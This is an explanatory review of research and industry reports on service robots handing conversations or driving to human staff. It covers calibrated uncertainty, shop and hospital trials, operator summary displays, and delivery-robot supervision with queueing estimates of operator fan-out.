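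### When a public place breaks the guarantee

None of this later work refutes the mathematics, but the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose builders close the station's north exit. All the calibration cases date from when it was open, so the model may still give the north exit a probability of 0.9. That leaves it as the only option, and the robot sends passengers to a locked door without asking anyone. A trade fair or a school holiday can have a similar effect by changing who asks and what they want.

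The evidence on changed conditions is mixed. Wang and colleagues moved their robot to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and kept the old threshold. The robot still planned 98.1% of missions correctly, against a target of 95%, but the kinds of mission were the same as before. *ELLIPSE* (2026) reports a failure in a different kind of model, which predicts a robot's path on staircases. The researchers calibrated one version on clean demonstrations, then drove the robot with sharp turns and zigzags. Its prediction sets were the smallest of any version tested and contained the true result least often. Calibrating on deliberately varied data made the sets contain the true result more often but also made them much larger, which in a guide robot would mean more requests for help.

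A venue can therefore recalibrate after a change, and the labelling is quick. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single decisions in about an hour and a half. Collecting realistic cases is harder. For *Into the Wild*, Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues (2025) sat beside support officers at a UK university to learn what students usually ask, before placing a robot there to answer such questions. They planned to start in January, but new managers cancelled the deployment, and the robot went in just before the next academic year. If the robot had used a threshold calibrated on questions from January, that threshold might not have suited the questions students asked in September.

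A robot can also have a low average failure rate and still serve one group of people badly. For *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano (2026) put a talking head based on GPT-4.1 in a tourist office, a building authority and a library in Stuttgart. The 49 people who filled in a questionnaire had spoken to it in 16 languages and the local dialect. Most had used German, and 11 of the languages and dialects had only one speaker each. If 90 of every 100 visitors speak German, a robot could fail four German speakers and six of the ten other visitors and still stay within a 10% limit on failures.

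The method also needs the right action to be among the options. Option E covers gaps in the list, but only if the model gives it enough probability when the right action is missing. A visitor in *Next-Gen Museum Guides* asked the robot to pause the tour so they could look around alone. The robot's software had functions for driving to another area and for ending the tour, but none for pausing, and it did not recognise the request. The robot also ended two other tours by accident because it misread an ambiguous phrase. KnowNo might have prevented those two mistakes by having the robot ask whether the visitor wanted to continue or end the tour, since both actions were available.

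Developers can reduce this problem by giving the robot a narrower job. In *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation*, Szabó, Visuri and colleagues (2026) followed advice from the developers of an earlier university host robot, which had brought little benefit, to concentrate on relevant tasks. Their campus robot could only greet people, give directions and pass the conversation to the visitor's smartwatch, and it did not use a language model to manage the conversation. With a fixed list of destinations, the right one is nearly always among the options.

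Speech recognition errors can break the guarantee. If the recogniser turns "north" into "south", the model may choose the right action for the wrong sentence. Developers can account for this risk by calibrating on recordings from the venue, labelled with what each visitor wanted. If they calibrate on typed questions instead, the threshold will make the robot ask for help too rarely.

Finally, Ren and colleagues assume that a person is there to help and gives the right answer, but at the railway station many visitors left before the operator took over. Whom the robot should ask also depends on what it is unsure about. The visitor can say which bus she wants, but perhaps only the staff know whether the north exit is open. In both cases KnowNo produces a set with more than one option, so the designers need another rule to decide whether the robot asks the visitor or calls an operator.

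### A reception robot in a Paris hospital

The European research project SPRING developed software for ARI, a wheeled humanoid robot 1.65 metres tall, to help patients at the Broca day hospital in Paris. Patients go there when doctors suspect dementia, usually with a relative or friend (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024, *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*). They often stay all day and spend much of it waiting.

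Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, compared two versions of ARI. The first used hand-written rules and stored replies. The second used Vicuna-13B, a small language model by the standards of 2026, with instructions written for the hospital. Ten older people tried the first version and 18 others the second. The researchers coded each exchange from video:

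| | Rules and stored replies (36 exchanges) | Language model (94 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful exchange | 25.0% | 74.5% |
| Silence or "I don't understand" | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| Irrelevant, incoherent or unsuitable answer | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Answer cut off | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical fault | 11.1% | 11.7% |

Some exchanges contained more than one error. Blavette and colleagues caution that the two groups were different people who may have asked different questions, and the team had also updated other parts of the robot. Still, the change is large, and the language model is the most likely main cause.

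As at the railway station, the software can register a failure to understand and call someone, but it may record an unsuitable answer as a normal reply. In one example, a patient asks for the time of an appointment and gets the hospital's opening hours. With the language model, the robot failed to understand in 16 exchanges and gave an unsuitable answer in 14. *Project Report* (2024), on a robot that gives information in public offices, recommends that the robot say whether it failed to hear the words or failed to understand them, so that the visitor knows whether to speak up or rephrase.

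The true number of wrong answers may be higher, because the researchers had no separate category for answers that were relevant and coherent but false. Patients were not a reliable check either, because some blamed their own hearing, mask or speech when a conversation failed. Others turned to the researcher who was in the room throughout. In an unattended waiting area, they would have had to find a member of staff.

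### Declining and sending people to staff

A robot that has no answer can say so and send the visitor to a person. In *Next-Gen Museum Guides*, visitors asked a robot that used GPT-4o mini an average of 7.3 questions each. It answered 51% correctly, said that it did not have the information for 31%, and failed to understand 17%. When one visitor asked for the most beautiful ocean liner ever built, the robot suggested asking the museum staff.

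These three categories cover nearly all the questions, so very few answers can have been counted as wrong. Either the model made few mistakes about the paintings, or the researchers counted some mistakes as correct answers because the replies seemed satisfactory.

A robot that refers people to staff too often can be useless, even if each referral is honest. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) describes the hospital team's third version of ARI, which had revised instructions and better speech recognition. Across the three versions, 97 patients and companions rated the robot. Its average usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100, just below the 72 that the researchers set as the minimum for a marketable product. But one companion who tried the third version complained that whenever they asked a question, "it tells me to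 go to the reception". The researchers do not report how often this happened. They also tested the robot in a quiet room, so a noisy waiting area might produce more failures and referrals.

Better checking would also take time. KnowNo uses the language model twice for each decision, once to write the options and once to choose among them. In Stuttgart, 10 of the 49 people who filled in the questionnaire already mentioned that the robot replied slowly. The extra delay matters less if the robot checks only answers that could cause harm if wrong, such as directions to a ward, and replies to small talk at once.

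The museum robot also could not call anyone, so visitors it sent to the staff had to find them and explain their request again. A robot that can alert the desk could send the visitor's question along with the options that passed the threshold, so the clerk would see at once what still had to be decided.

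## A shop robot whose customers rarely reached the clerks

*From Metrics to Meaning* describes a 12-day experiment that researchers from the internet company CyberAgent and the University of Osaka ran in a Japanese bedding shop during normal opening hours. Clerks approached only 68 of the 825 groups that stopped while a robot was at the entrance, although the clerks were just a few metres away.

The robot, Sota, is a 28-centimetre-tall humanoid with a childlike face. It chatted using a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and a small screen showed product information. Its job was to attract passers-by so that the clerks could take over and sell, so every successful encounter included a handoff, not just those where the robot failed. Some of the goods cost 400,000 to 500,000 yen, according to the manager, and customers expect a person to explain a purchase like that.

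The researchers chose not to tell the clerks when to step in or program the robot to call them, because a script would have given the staff extra work and might have clashed with their other duties.

### From rates to counts

The researchers compared three arrangements for four days each: no robot, the robot alone, and the robot on a white display stand 1.68 metres tall. They alternated the arrangements to balance weekdays and weekends, and counted from video what passing groups did. The published results are mostly percentages of the groups that stopped, but the numbers of groups follow from them:

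| | No robot | Robot alone | Robot on stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups passing | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Stopped | 147 (0.73%) | 328 (1.50%) | 497 (2.48%) |
| *Of those that stopped:* | | | |
| A clerk approached them | 29 (19.73%) | 44 (13.41%) | 24 (4.83%) |
| Entered the shop | 47 (31.97%) | 66 (20.12%) | 47 (9.46%) |
| Entered right after a clerk's approach | 13 (8.84%) | 5 (1.52%) | 4 (0.80%) |
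| Got more than 30 seconds of help inside | 27 (18.37%) | 20 (6.10%) | 20 (4.02%) |
| Bought something | 17 (11.56%) | 18 (5.49%) | 13 (2.62%) |

Clerks approached 44 groups with the robot alone, up from 29 without it, although the percentages suggest that they withdrew as soon as it arrived. The percentage fell only because more than twice as many groups stopped, and the fall was small enough to be chance. With the stand, the number of approaches dropped to 24. The stand also led 350 more groups to stop than the bare entrance did, but the same number entered the shop.

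Purchases as a share of everyone who passed did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. But with only 17 purchases to compare against, sales to these groups could have risen or fallen by half without the experiment detecting it, so the results don't show whether the robot was good for business.

### A crowd of children

The robot also changed who stopped. Adult-only groups fell from 76% of the groups that stopped to 25% with the robot alone and 18% with the stand. Their number fell from 112 to 81 and 89, respectively, so the robot did not draw in more adults shopping without children and may have put some off. Groups of children on their own rose from 4 to 95 and 200, and families from 30 to 146 and 208.

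A clerk has little reason to approach two ten-year-olds about a mattress, so some of the fall in approaches is not a failure. The researchers do not report how often clerks approached each type of group. If clerks never approached unaccompanied children, they approached roughly 20% of the groups that included an adult when there was no robot, 19% with the robot alone and 8% with the stand. Unaccompanied children would then account for nearly all of the fall with the robot alone.

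Unaccompanied children explain only about half of the fall with the stand. At the rate without a robot, clerks would have approached about 98 of the 497 groups, or 74 more than they did. Unaccompanied children account for 38 of those 74, which leaves 36 unexplained, or about nine a day. Probably not all of those 36 were missed handoffs, because parents waiting for a child to finish talking to a robot are less likely to want a bed than adults who stop at a bedding shop for their own reasons. The changed crowd therefore explains at least half of the fall, and possibly much more. It would explain all of it if clerks approached only groups without children, but two of the clerks described approaching families.

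The table contains better evidence of trouble with the handoff itself. Without the robot, 13 of the 29 groups that a clerk approached went straight into the shop, compared with 5 of 44 with the robot alone and 4 of 24 with the stand. The numbers are small, and the crowd must again be part of the reason for the drop, but clerks also start from a worse position when they step into a conversation between a robot and a child than when they greet somebody looking at pillows.

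### Why the clerks waited

In the week after the experiment, the researchers interviewed the manager and five clerks, almost none of whom had worked with a robot before. Several had been reluctant to interrupt. The manager said they had to watch for a pause, because customers would not listen to a clerk while the robot was talking.

However, a clerk standing nearby could not easily tell whether the robot had finished or was about to speak again. The robot sometimes fell silent while its software prepared a reply, and sometimes it misheard the customer and the conversation went wrong. The remote operators in the pilot experiments by Kawai and colleagues had also held back, partly out of politeness, even though nobody else was there to help the character they were watching.

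Clerks waited even longer before approaching children. One let a child enjoy the robot and stepped in only when the child lost interest, by which time the family may also have been ready to leave. Clerks also became less interested in approaching once they realised how few of these people meant to buy anything, and the manager said the shop didn't "actually want child traffic."

The stand unintentionally made this worse. One clerk liked it because it marked out the robot's space and fewer children grabbed at the robot. But it also gave people enough to do at the doorway that they could ask a question, squeeze the sample pillow and walk on satisfied. The stand's platform was 82 centimetres high. The manager wanted the robot higher, at 150 to 160 centimetres, so that adults would be comfortable talking to it and children would not.

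One clerk successfully stepped in when a child who was playing with the robot called a parent over. The clerk asked the parent whether she would like to try the product. This is a good cue because the parent has just arrived, so the clerk is not interrupting anyone.

### Triggers and spoken cues

*From Metrics to Meaning* recommends that shops agree in advance on what should bring a clerk over. Its suggested triggers are a lull in the conversation, a signal from the robot, and a customer touching the sample for longer than a set time. The researchers tested none of them, but their data give some idea of how the triggers would perform.

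A trigger that called a clerk when customers touched a sample would need a strict time limit. About 209 groups touched a sample with the robot alone and 232 with the stand, so a trigger that responded to every touch would have called a clerk more than 50 times a day. Clerks had approached 11 groups a day with the robot alone and 6 with the stand. Many of the trigger's calls would have been for children squeezing a pillow, and clerks who are repeatedly called over for nothing will stop going. A camera that distinguished adults from children would probably help more than a longer time limit.

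A lull has the opposite weakness, because the clerks could not interpret lulls. The robot's software, however, registers whether a reply is still on its way, which the clerks could not tell, so a small light could show staff when the robot has finished its turn. The researchers suggest a light or screen signal for the clerk, or a turn of the robot's head towards the interior, as alternatives to having the robot announce the clerk out loud.

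Those quieter signals matter because customers may react badly when a robot openly calls a clerk. The researchers cite an earlier study of their own, *From Attraction to Engagement* (2025), as evidence for this, but give no figures. They still recommend a spoken cue and advise shops to adjust its strength according to how customers respond.

Why customers would mind is uncertain, but one possible reason is that the robot seems to be giving the orders. The Academy of Marketing Science's *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters* summarises research in which customers responded better to robots presented as assistants to human professionals than to robots in charge of them, and reacted less negatively to robots when the customers had some choice. A simpler explanation is that somebody who stopped to look at a robot doesn't want a sales pitch. In either case, customers should respond better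 to "Would you like me to fetch someone?" than to an announcement that a clerk is coming, because they can say no and save the clerk a wasted walk.

This objection applies mainly to selling. Visitors to the railway station robot had asked for directions and left because nothing seemed to be happening, so they would have had much less reason to resent being told that help was coming.

### Two bakeries

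Robots can talk openly to clerks without annoying customers, at least in a bakery. For *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks* (2023), Okafuji, Song and colleagues put the same model of robot in two bakeries, one in Osaka and one in Kyoto, for 15 days in April 2022. Each robot greeted customers and recommended five of the roughly 50 kinds of bread. Four voice actors secretly spoke through the robots in a childlike voice, so the results do not depend on speech recognition.

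In one bakery, the clerks interacted with the robot only to tell it when fresh bread was ready. In the other, they joined in when it spoke. When the robot recommended the salt bread, a clerk repeated the recommendation. When it called out that customers had arrived, a clerk thanked it and welcomed the customers.

The researchers compared the recommended breads' share of all bread sold while the robot was working and while it was switched off:

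| | Robot off | Robot on |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks worked with the robot | 7.1% (305 of 4,305 items) | 8.6% (400 of 4,637) |
| Clerks left it alone | 15.5% (264 of 1,707) | 14.5% (345 of 2,373) |

The rise at the collaborating bakery was statistically significant, but the fall at the other was not. The collaborating bakery sold about 71 more of the recommended items than it would have at the old share, or roughly five a day. Some of these probably replaced other bread, because the measure is a share and not total sales.

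Customers were also more likely to interact with the robot in the bakery where the clerks collaborated with it. According to the trend lines that Okafuji and colleagues fitted, 32% to 40% of customers did so, compared with 17% to 20% in the other bakery. Customers in the collaborating bakery also rated the robot higher on all seven questions, including how trustworthy it was and how easy it was to talk to. The robot's effect on sales grew over time in both shops. In the second week, the recommended breads sold better with the robot on than off even where the clerks ignored it, so the clerks may have helped partly by getting people used to the robot sooner.

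Several problems limit how far these figures can be trusted. Each arrangement was tried in only one shop, and the two shops sold different bread. The robots worked from ten until two and from three until five, so the figures compare late morning and afternoon with breakfast and evening. People often buy several items at once, so the statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is.

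The most serious problem is that the clerks were recommending products themselves, with lines such as "We recommend the salt bread today!" The experiment had no period in which clerks did this without a robot, so some or all of the extra sales may have come from the clerks. Okafuji and colleagues attribute the effect to social influence, meaning that customers accept a robot more readily when the staff visibly do. The higher ratings and interaction rates fit that explanation, but the sales figures fit both social influence and the clerks' own recommendations.

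They also conclude that working with the robot did not burden the clerks much. However, the voice actors completed the detailed workload questionnaire, while the clerks only answered whether working with the robot frustrated them. The clerks also knew that a person was speaking through the robot, and chatting all day with a skilled performer is easier than chatting with software that pauses and mishears.

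The robot told clerks that customers had come in, as shop staff ordinarily might, but it never handed anyone over to a salesperson. A robot in the bedding shop could similarly tell a clerk, within the customer's hearing, that somebody is asking about pillow firmness, and let the clerk decide whether to come. Nobody has tested this, but the robot would not appear to give orders, and the clerk would arrive knowing what the customer wanted.

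### What the person taking over needs to know

*From Metrics to Meaning* also proposes showing staff a one-sentence summary, such as "Discussing pillow firmness and size", on a small screen or a phone that customers cannot see, to help clerks start the conversation. One sentence is probably enough for a clerk in the same room, because the clerk can see the customer and ask about the rest.

A remote operator has more catching up to do. Yamashita and Higashinaka (2022), in *Optimal Summaries for Enabling a Smooth Handover in Chat-Oriented Dialogue*, gave people different kinds of summary when they took over a conversation from a chat system. The two that worked best were a short written summary with the last thing said before the handover, and the last five utterances on their own. The researchers recommended the five utterances because copying them takes almost no computing. Both options included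 the exact words the person taking over had to reply to, which a topic sentence alone leaves out.

Two long trials then tested summaries in public at Nifrel, a combined aquarium and zoo near Osaka. In the earlier one, described in a Japanese press release (CyberAgent, 2023), six robots guided visitors for 26 days. Two operators watched and stepped in more than 2,000 times when a robot could not cope. The cases the language model could not handle often required recognising a person or knowing what was happening around the robot. A better model alone would not fix this, because the model never received that information.

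The later trial ran for 28 days at the end of 2024, with one operator watching either four or six robots. Yamashita, Mochizuki and colleagues (2026) report it in a Japanese conference paper on summaries for handovers. Each day the operator used one of three displays: the raw transcript, a prose summary, or a summary written as a shorter dialogue that showed who had said what. The operator rated the display after each of the 654 takeovers.

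In one example from the paper, the short dialogue made a speech recognition problem easier to spot than the prose summary did. The recogniser transcribed a visitor's words as "hidden bear path", which in Japanese sounds much like the word for clownfish, and the robot guessed correctly and talked about clownfish. The recogniser then transcribed a question about a guide to kimonos, and the robot apologised and told the visitor to ask a curator. The visitor had probably said *ikimono*, "living things", a more likely topic at an aquarium. The prose summary described the first exchange only as being about where the clownfish were. The short dialogue kept the odd phrase beside the robot's guess, so an operator could see that the recogniser was making mistakes and suspect that "kimonos" was another.

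The best display depended on how busy the operator was:

| | Four robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful | Prose summary | Short dialogue |
| Least useful | Short dialogue | Prose summary |
| Frustration | No significant difference | Lowest with the short dialogue, highest with prose |

With four robots, operators had time to enlarge the video and listen, so they already knew who had said what and needed only a reminder of the topic. With six, they relied on the text. The prose summaries were slightly shorter than the dialogues, so brevity does not explain the dialogues' advantage. Even the raw transcripts averaged only about a hundred Japanese characters, or a few short sentences.

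These results come from four operators, and each combination of display and workload was tested for only four or five days, so one quiet weekend or one cheerful operator could have shifted the ratings. An earlier comparison by the same group, with three robots per operator, found no significant difference in usefulness between prose and dialogue. That fits the explanation that the format matters only when the operator is short of time.

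Operators may have missed more problems when they had more robots to watch, which the ratings would not show. They took over 315 times in 14 days with four robots and 339 times in 14 days with six, so 50% more robots led to only 8% more takeovers. The two extra robots may have stood in quieter spots, or fewer visitors may have come on those days. But an operator who must notice each problem unaided will probably miss more of them with six screens than with four. Yamashita and colleagues did not count the visitors who needed help and got none.

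### Taking over halfway through a shopping trip

The last five utterances are of little use when a problem began twenty minutes earlier. Kleer, Feick and colleagues (2024), at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), address this case in *Towards Remote Expert Supported Autonomous Assistant Robots in Shopping Environments*. They imagine a customer who walks round a shop with a robot, choosing clothes for a wedding. The robot can say where things are and which sizes are in stock. When the customer asks which shoes would go with the shirt, jacket and trousers, the robot transfers control to a remote expert.

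Their software first limits what counts as a reason to transfer. A question about a product may go to the expert, but one about the diameter of the Earth should not. It then builds a summary in three steps:

1. It keeps the sentences from the conversation that concern the products in question.
2. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, one for each word, with rare words counting for more. It compares sentences by the angle between these lists. The score is 1 if two sentences use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.
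3. It groups sentences with high scores, so that everything said about the jacket, for example, should end up together.

The method has trouble with ordinary speech. "Do you have it in a different size?" contains no product name, so the software has to work out what "it" refers to before it can classify the sentence. Kleer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the right number of groups may depend on the expert. A language model could now handle both difficulties more easily, although the researchers warn that it would need a lot of information about the shop.

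The expert's screen shows the reason for the transfer, a map of the route, the summary, the full transcript, and live and recorded video. In the wedding example, the shopping basket contains the shirt and trousers but not the jacket. The expert drags a slider back to watch what happened when the customer and the robot visited the jacket section.

Kleer and colleagues tried this on a recorded half-hour shopping tour but did not test it with experts serving real customers, so it is unclear how long the search takes. An expert could also ask, "Which jacket did you choose?" That takes a few seconds and a little patience from the customer, and it may well be quicker than finding the right stretch of video. It also avoids giving a stranger half an hour of footage, which in the researchers' scenario includes a trip to the washroom. Kleer and colleagues suggest asking customers for permission before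 the transfer, or blurring their faces and altering their voices.

### Whether a person's help repairs the damage

All of this work assumes that a customer let down by a robot will be satisfied once a person steps in, which is plausible but has only weak support from field evidence. At Nifrel, the operators themselves estimated visitors' satisfaction after each takeover. With six robots, they thought visitors were happiest on the days with the short dialogues, when the operators were also least frustrated. An operator who has just had an easy time is likely to think the visitor did too.

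Ratings from people who used the service are better evidence. Visitors to the station robot rated it higher when an operator was available, and in the listening experiment by Kawai and colleagues, most of the users who experienced a takeover thought it had improved the conversation. Neither result isolates the effect of recovering from a failure. Station visitors rated the whole visit, including visits in which nothing went wrong, and the robot gave the operator's answers in its own voice, so visitors may simply have thought the robot was better.

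Customers do want a way to correct a robot's mistakes. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) reports a trial in which robots took orders and served items. The robots delivered the right item in only 21 of 38 tasks, mostly because they misheard the order or picked up the wrong object. Users gave an average score of 4.5 when asked whether they had wanted to give further instructions or point out a mistake, well above the 3.1 they gave when asked whether they had felt anxious. In response, the researchers let customers correct the robot with a button, without involving staff. That may be enough when the robot brings the wrong drink, and it is quicker than waiting for a waiter.

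A shop could test human recovery directly by sending a clerk at once after a random half of the failures it detects and letting the robot try again after the rest. It would then compare how many customers stayed, bought something and came back. Yamashita and colleagues propose measuring how long conversations last and how many visitors walk off, instead of asking the operator. But a long conversation can mean either that the visitor is enjoying it or that the robot keeps misunderstanding the same question.

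## Delivery robots and the people who supervise them

Delivery robots mostly need help with moving rather than talking, and companies run them in much larger numbers than any of the robots described so far. The South Korean delivery app Baemin has used them in the Gangnam district of Seoul since February 2025. Its robots, called Dilly, carry groceries from one of Baemin's own shops to the ground floor of the customer's building. The lid unlocks electronically when the customer collects the order.

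In December 2026 Baemin's operator, Woowa Brothers, said that the robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, gives the company's other main figures:

| | At launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | More than 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | About 2.5 km |
| Distance driven autonomously per month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
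| Robots per remote operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 |
| Remote interventions per delivery | Not given | About one-eighth of the launch figure |

The time from dispatch to pickup also fell by 17% between March 2025 and October 2026, while the average distance per order rose by 17%.

Byun (2026), in a Korean article on the service's second year, puts the fleet at 20 robots working 14 hours a day. A fan-out of more than 20 therefore means that one operator can cover the whole fleet, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the same person could manage 40. The fleet travels 7,000 kilometres a month, or about 17 kilometres in each hour of service. If a moving robot averages a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, only three or four are moving at a typical moment, though more will be out at busy times. The rest are charging, waiting for an order or standing at a traffic light or a customer's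 door.

### Tasks instead of screens

Woowa Brothers credits the gains to a change in how operators work. At launch, an operator had to watch two or three robots constantly on a screen. Now the software gives an operator a specific task when a robot needs help, and the operator does not have to watch the others. By April 2026, one person could look after more than ten robots this way. The railway station robot worked the same way on a small scale, since its operator did not follow the conversations between calls.

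Watching robots takes up an operator's time even when nothing happens, unlike answering requests. Watching also becomes less reliable as the number of screens grows, judging by the takeover counts at the Nifrel aquarium.

*Attune* describes a way to find out what makes an operator look from one robot to another. Participants watched two robots, each filmed by three cameras, while software tracked their gaze. They then replayed some of their switches between views and explained why they had made them. A language model labelled further switches and drew up a profile for each participant to check. Several people shared some patterns, while others varied with the person and the scene. A designer could use such a profile to stop one robot from making eye-catching movements while another is doing something risky. But the study used only two robots, and nobody could follow the views from 20 in this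 way, so in a fleet the size of Baemin's the software has to direct the operator's attention.

Some of the fall in interventions may come from the new arrangement, because operators who aren't watching a robot approach a crowd can't take over as a precaution when it would have managed alone. The count would then fall even if the robot drove no better than before. Woowa Brothers has also improved the driving, for instance by updating its maps with roadworks that the robots record on their daily trips. Ryu (2026) reports in a Korean article on how the robots learn that the company also tests its software on virtual roads, which cut outdoor testing time by 40%. The published figures do not separate these effects.

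When supervisors wait for robots to request help, they can miss cases where a robot should have asked but didn't. If a robot takes a wrong turn or crosses a road badly without asking for help, that stretch still counts towards the 99.2%. The company could therefore raise the share of autonomous distance, cut interventions and increase fan-out simply by making the robots slower to ask. The shorter delivery times are some evidence that this hasn't happened, because robots that got stuck without calling anyone would arrive late. But delivery times wouldn't reveal whether a robot that arrived promptly had driven dangerously.

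A robot may also lose its connection and be unable to send a request for help, so the control centre has to treat a loss of contact as a request. In interviews for *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), people in the industry gave lost connections and blocked routes as being among the main reasons for remote operators to get involved.

### What a share of distance leaves open

The 99.2% is a share of distance, although the headline of Lee's article presents it as a share of journeys, and the two can be very different. Suppose a journey, including the return, is 3 kilometres long. The robot then has help for 0.8% of it, or 24 metres, about enough to cross a wide road. If an operator steered every robot across one such road, every journey would involve help, and the company could still report 99.2%. It could report the same figure if nine journeys in ten needed no help and the tenth needed 240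 metres of steering.

The fleet's 0.8% comes to about 56 kilometres a month, or just under 2 kilometres a day. That would mean about 190 interventions a day if operators steer for 10 metres at a time, or 19 if they steer for 100 metres. Some interventions may add no distance, because the operator only checks through the cameras that the way is clear and lets the robot continue. The time a robot spends waiting for an operator adds no distance either.

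The fall to one-eighth is similarly incomplete, because the company gave no starting point. The rate may have fallen from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from eight for every ten deliveries to one. In either case, the total number of interventions has probably risen, since the robots now drive more than a hundred times as far each month as they did at launch.

The length and location of interventions also matter. Rojas (2026) says in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that interventions cluster at crossings, roadworks and sudden obstacles, but gives no counts. The article's full headline adds that remote staff steer the Seoul robots through every crosswalk, but nothing in the article supports this.

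*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) provides better evidence about the places where delivery robots have difficulty. Cheon and Shin spent more than 120 hours over two weeks walking beside robots in two other test areas of Seoul, where different companies ran the services. Kerb ramps, drainage grates, slight slopes and the raised paving that guides blind pedestrians all disrupted the robots. At some crossings, the green light was too short for a robot to get across. A shopkeeper said that when a parked bicycle was in the way, the robot waited until somebody moved the bicycle.

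A parked bicycle is a temporary obstacle, but a ramp or short green light that gives a robot trouble will do so on every trip along that street. A company that logs where its robots call for help can route them around such places or ask the city for a longer green phase. Either should save operators more work than a faster control screen.

### What other companies disclose

The American company Serve Robotics runs a much larger fleet. It told investors that it had 2,000 robots in 20 cities at the end of 2025 (Serve Robotics, 2026). According to Rojas, the company announced in December 2026 that new driving software had cut interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Rojas presents this as hard data on how often people step in, but the earlier rate is unknown, so the new one is too. BTW Media's *serve robotics has to prove the delivery not the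 robot* found no published rate of remote assistance for Serve's deliveries, and argues that the labour cost of each delivery depends on that rate.

Starship Technologies, which started in Estonia, is larger still. It has more than 3,000 robots in eight countries and has completed 10 million deliveries, according to a Korean interview with the head of Baemin's robotics laboratory (Jeon, 2026). In about 2019, when Starship had 200 robots, a spokesman said in *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* (Communications of the ACM) that they already drove 99% autonomously. Six years later, Baemin started with two or three robots per operator, so either 99% is harder to reach in Gangnam or the figure depends heavily on what a company counts.

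Coco, another delivery company, has said more about its aims than its results. Its chief executive and a colleague said in an interview that they wanted one operator to manage several robots at once. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, an analysis of that interview, adds that idle operators can switch to robots in another country and that control passes to the operator in under 300 milliseconds. That time covers only the connection, and the operator still has to work out what the robot is stuck on.

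Some companies hire outside firms for this work. TaskUs' *Saving Dinner from the Last-Mile Robot Delivery Chaos* advertises remote pilots who take over when robots stall at intersections or in crowds. It first reports that supervisors were on duty 95% of the time, against a target of 87.5%. This figure doesn't measure how quickly they responded.

Cognicept, an earlier firm in Singapore, had 14 operators who received an alert when a customer's robot hit a problem. They looked through the robot's cameras and steered it free or corrected its position on the map. Cognicept's chief executive told Communications of the ACM that it took 300 to 500 robots to keep one person fully occupied. That works out to an average of about 7 to 12 seconds of help per robot per hour. The firm's first customer had 60 hotel robots, far too few to keep an operator busy, so it made sense to share operators with other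 companies.

Remote operators sometimes needed help from staff on site. When a drunk wedding guest took a hotel robot up to his room, the Cognicept operator saw odd error codes, checked the video and had to tell the hotel staff where to find the robot. Helen Greiner, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, objected to outsourcing remote help because a company that does so no longer learns when its robots need help, and so loses the information it needs to improve them.

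### How many robots one operator can serve

Robotics researchers estimate the greatest possible fan-out from two quantities. The neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs help, and the interaction time is how long each intervention takes:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" stands for the robot that the operator is helping while the others work alone. The interaction time should include the time the operator spends switching to that robot and understanding the situation, as well as steering.

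Suppose each robot needs one two-minute intervention an hour and works alone for the other 58 minutes. The formula then gives 58 ÷ 2 + 1 = 30 robots. Thirty robots would keep the operator busy for the whole hour, and the formula works only if no two robots need help at the same time. Twenty robots would occupy the operator for only 40 minutes of the hour, but some would still have to wait because robots need help at random moments.

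Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long a robot will wait for help. The simplest model assumes that requests arrive at random and that most interventions are short but a few are long. If the operator is busy for a share *b* of the time and an intervention takes *T* minutes on average, the average wait before help begins is *bT* ÷ (1 − *b*) minutes. For 20 robots, *b* is two-thirds and *T* is 2, so the average wait is four minutes.

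| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |

Adding seven robots to a fleet of 20 makes the average wait more than four times as long, even though the operator still has six free minutes an hour.

The model overestimates waits for a small fleet. It assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting, but a robot that is waiting for help can't make another request. When the calculation allows for this, the average wait is between two and three minutes with 20 robots and between five and six with 27, so a third more robots still roughly doubles the wait.

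The model is too optimistic in another respect, because requests for help bunch together. People order food and groceries at similar times, and robots on the same route get stuck at the same ramp. A fault that stopped the whole fleet at once would bunch the requests far more closely.

Companies can shorten the wait without hiring anyone by making interventions shorter, which helps more than making them rarer. In the simple model with 20 robots, halving the number of requests cuts the average wait from four minutes to one. Halving the length of each intervention cuts it to 30 seconds, although the operator's total workload is the same in both cases. Anything that helps the operator understand the problem faster is therefore valuable, such as a request that includes the reason and opens the right camera view.

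The other measure is to let operators share their robots. When two operators supervise 20 robots each, a robot that requests help waits four minutes on average. If the same two people answer requests from all 40, the average falls to about a minute and a half, because a robot waits only when both are busy. Sharing favours large fleets and firms like Cognicept. But Bilge Mutlu, who runs a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, warned in Communications of the ACM that operators who keep switching between different kinds of robot may burn out.

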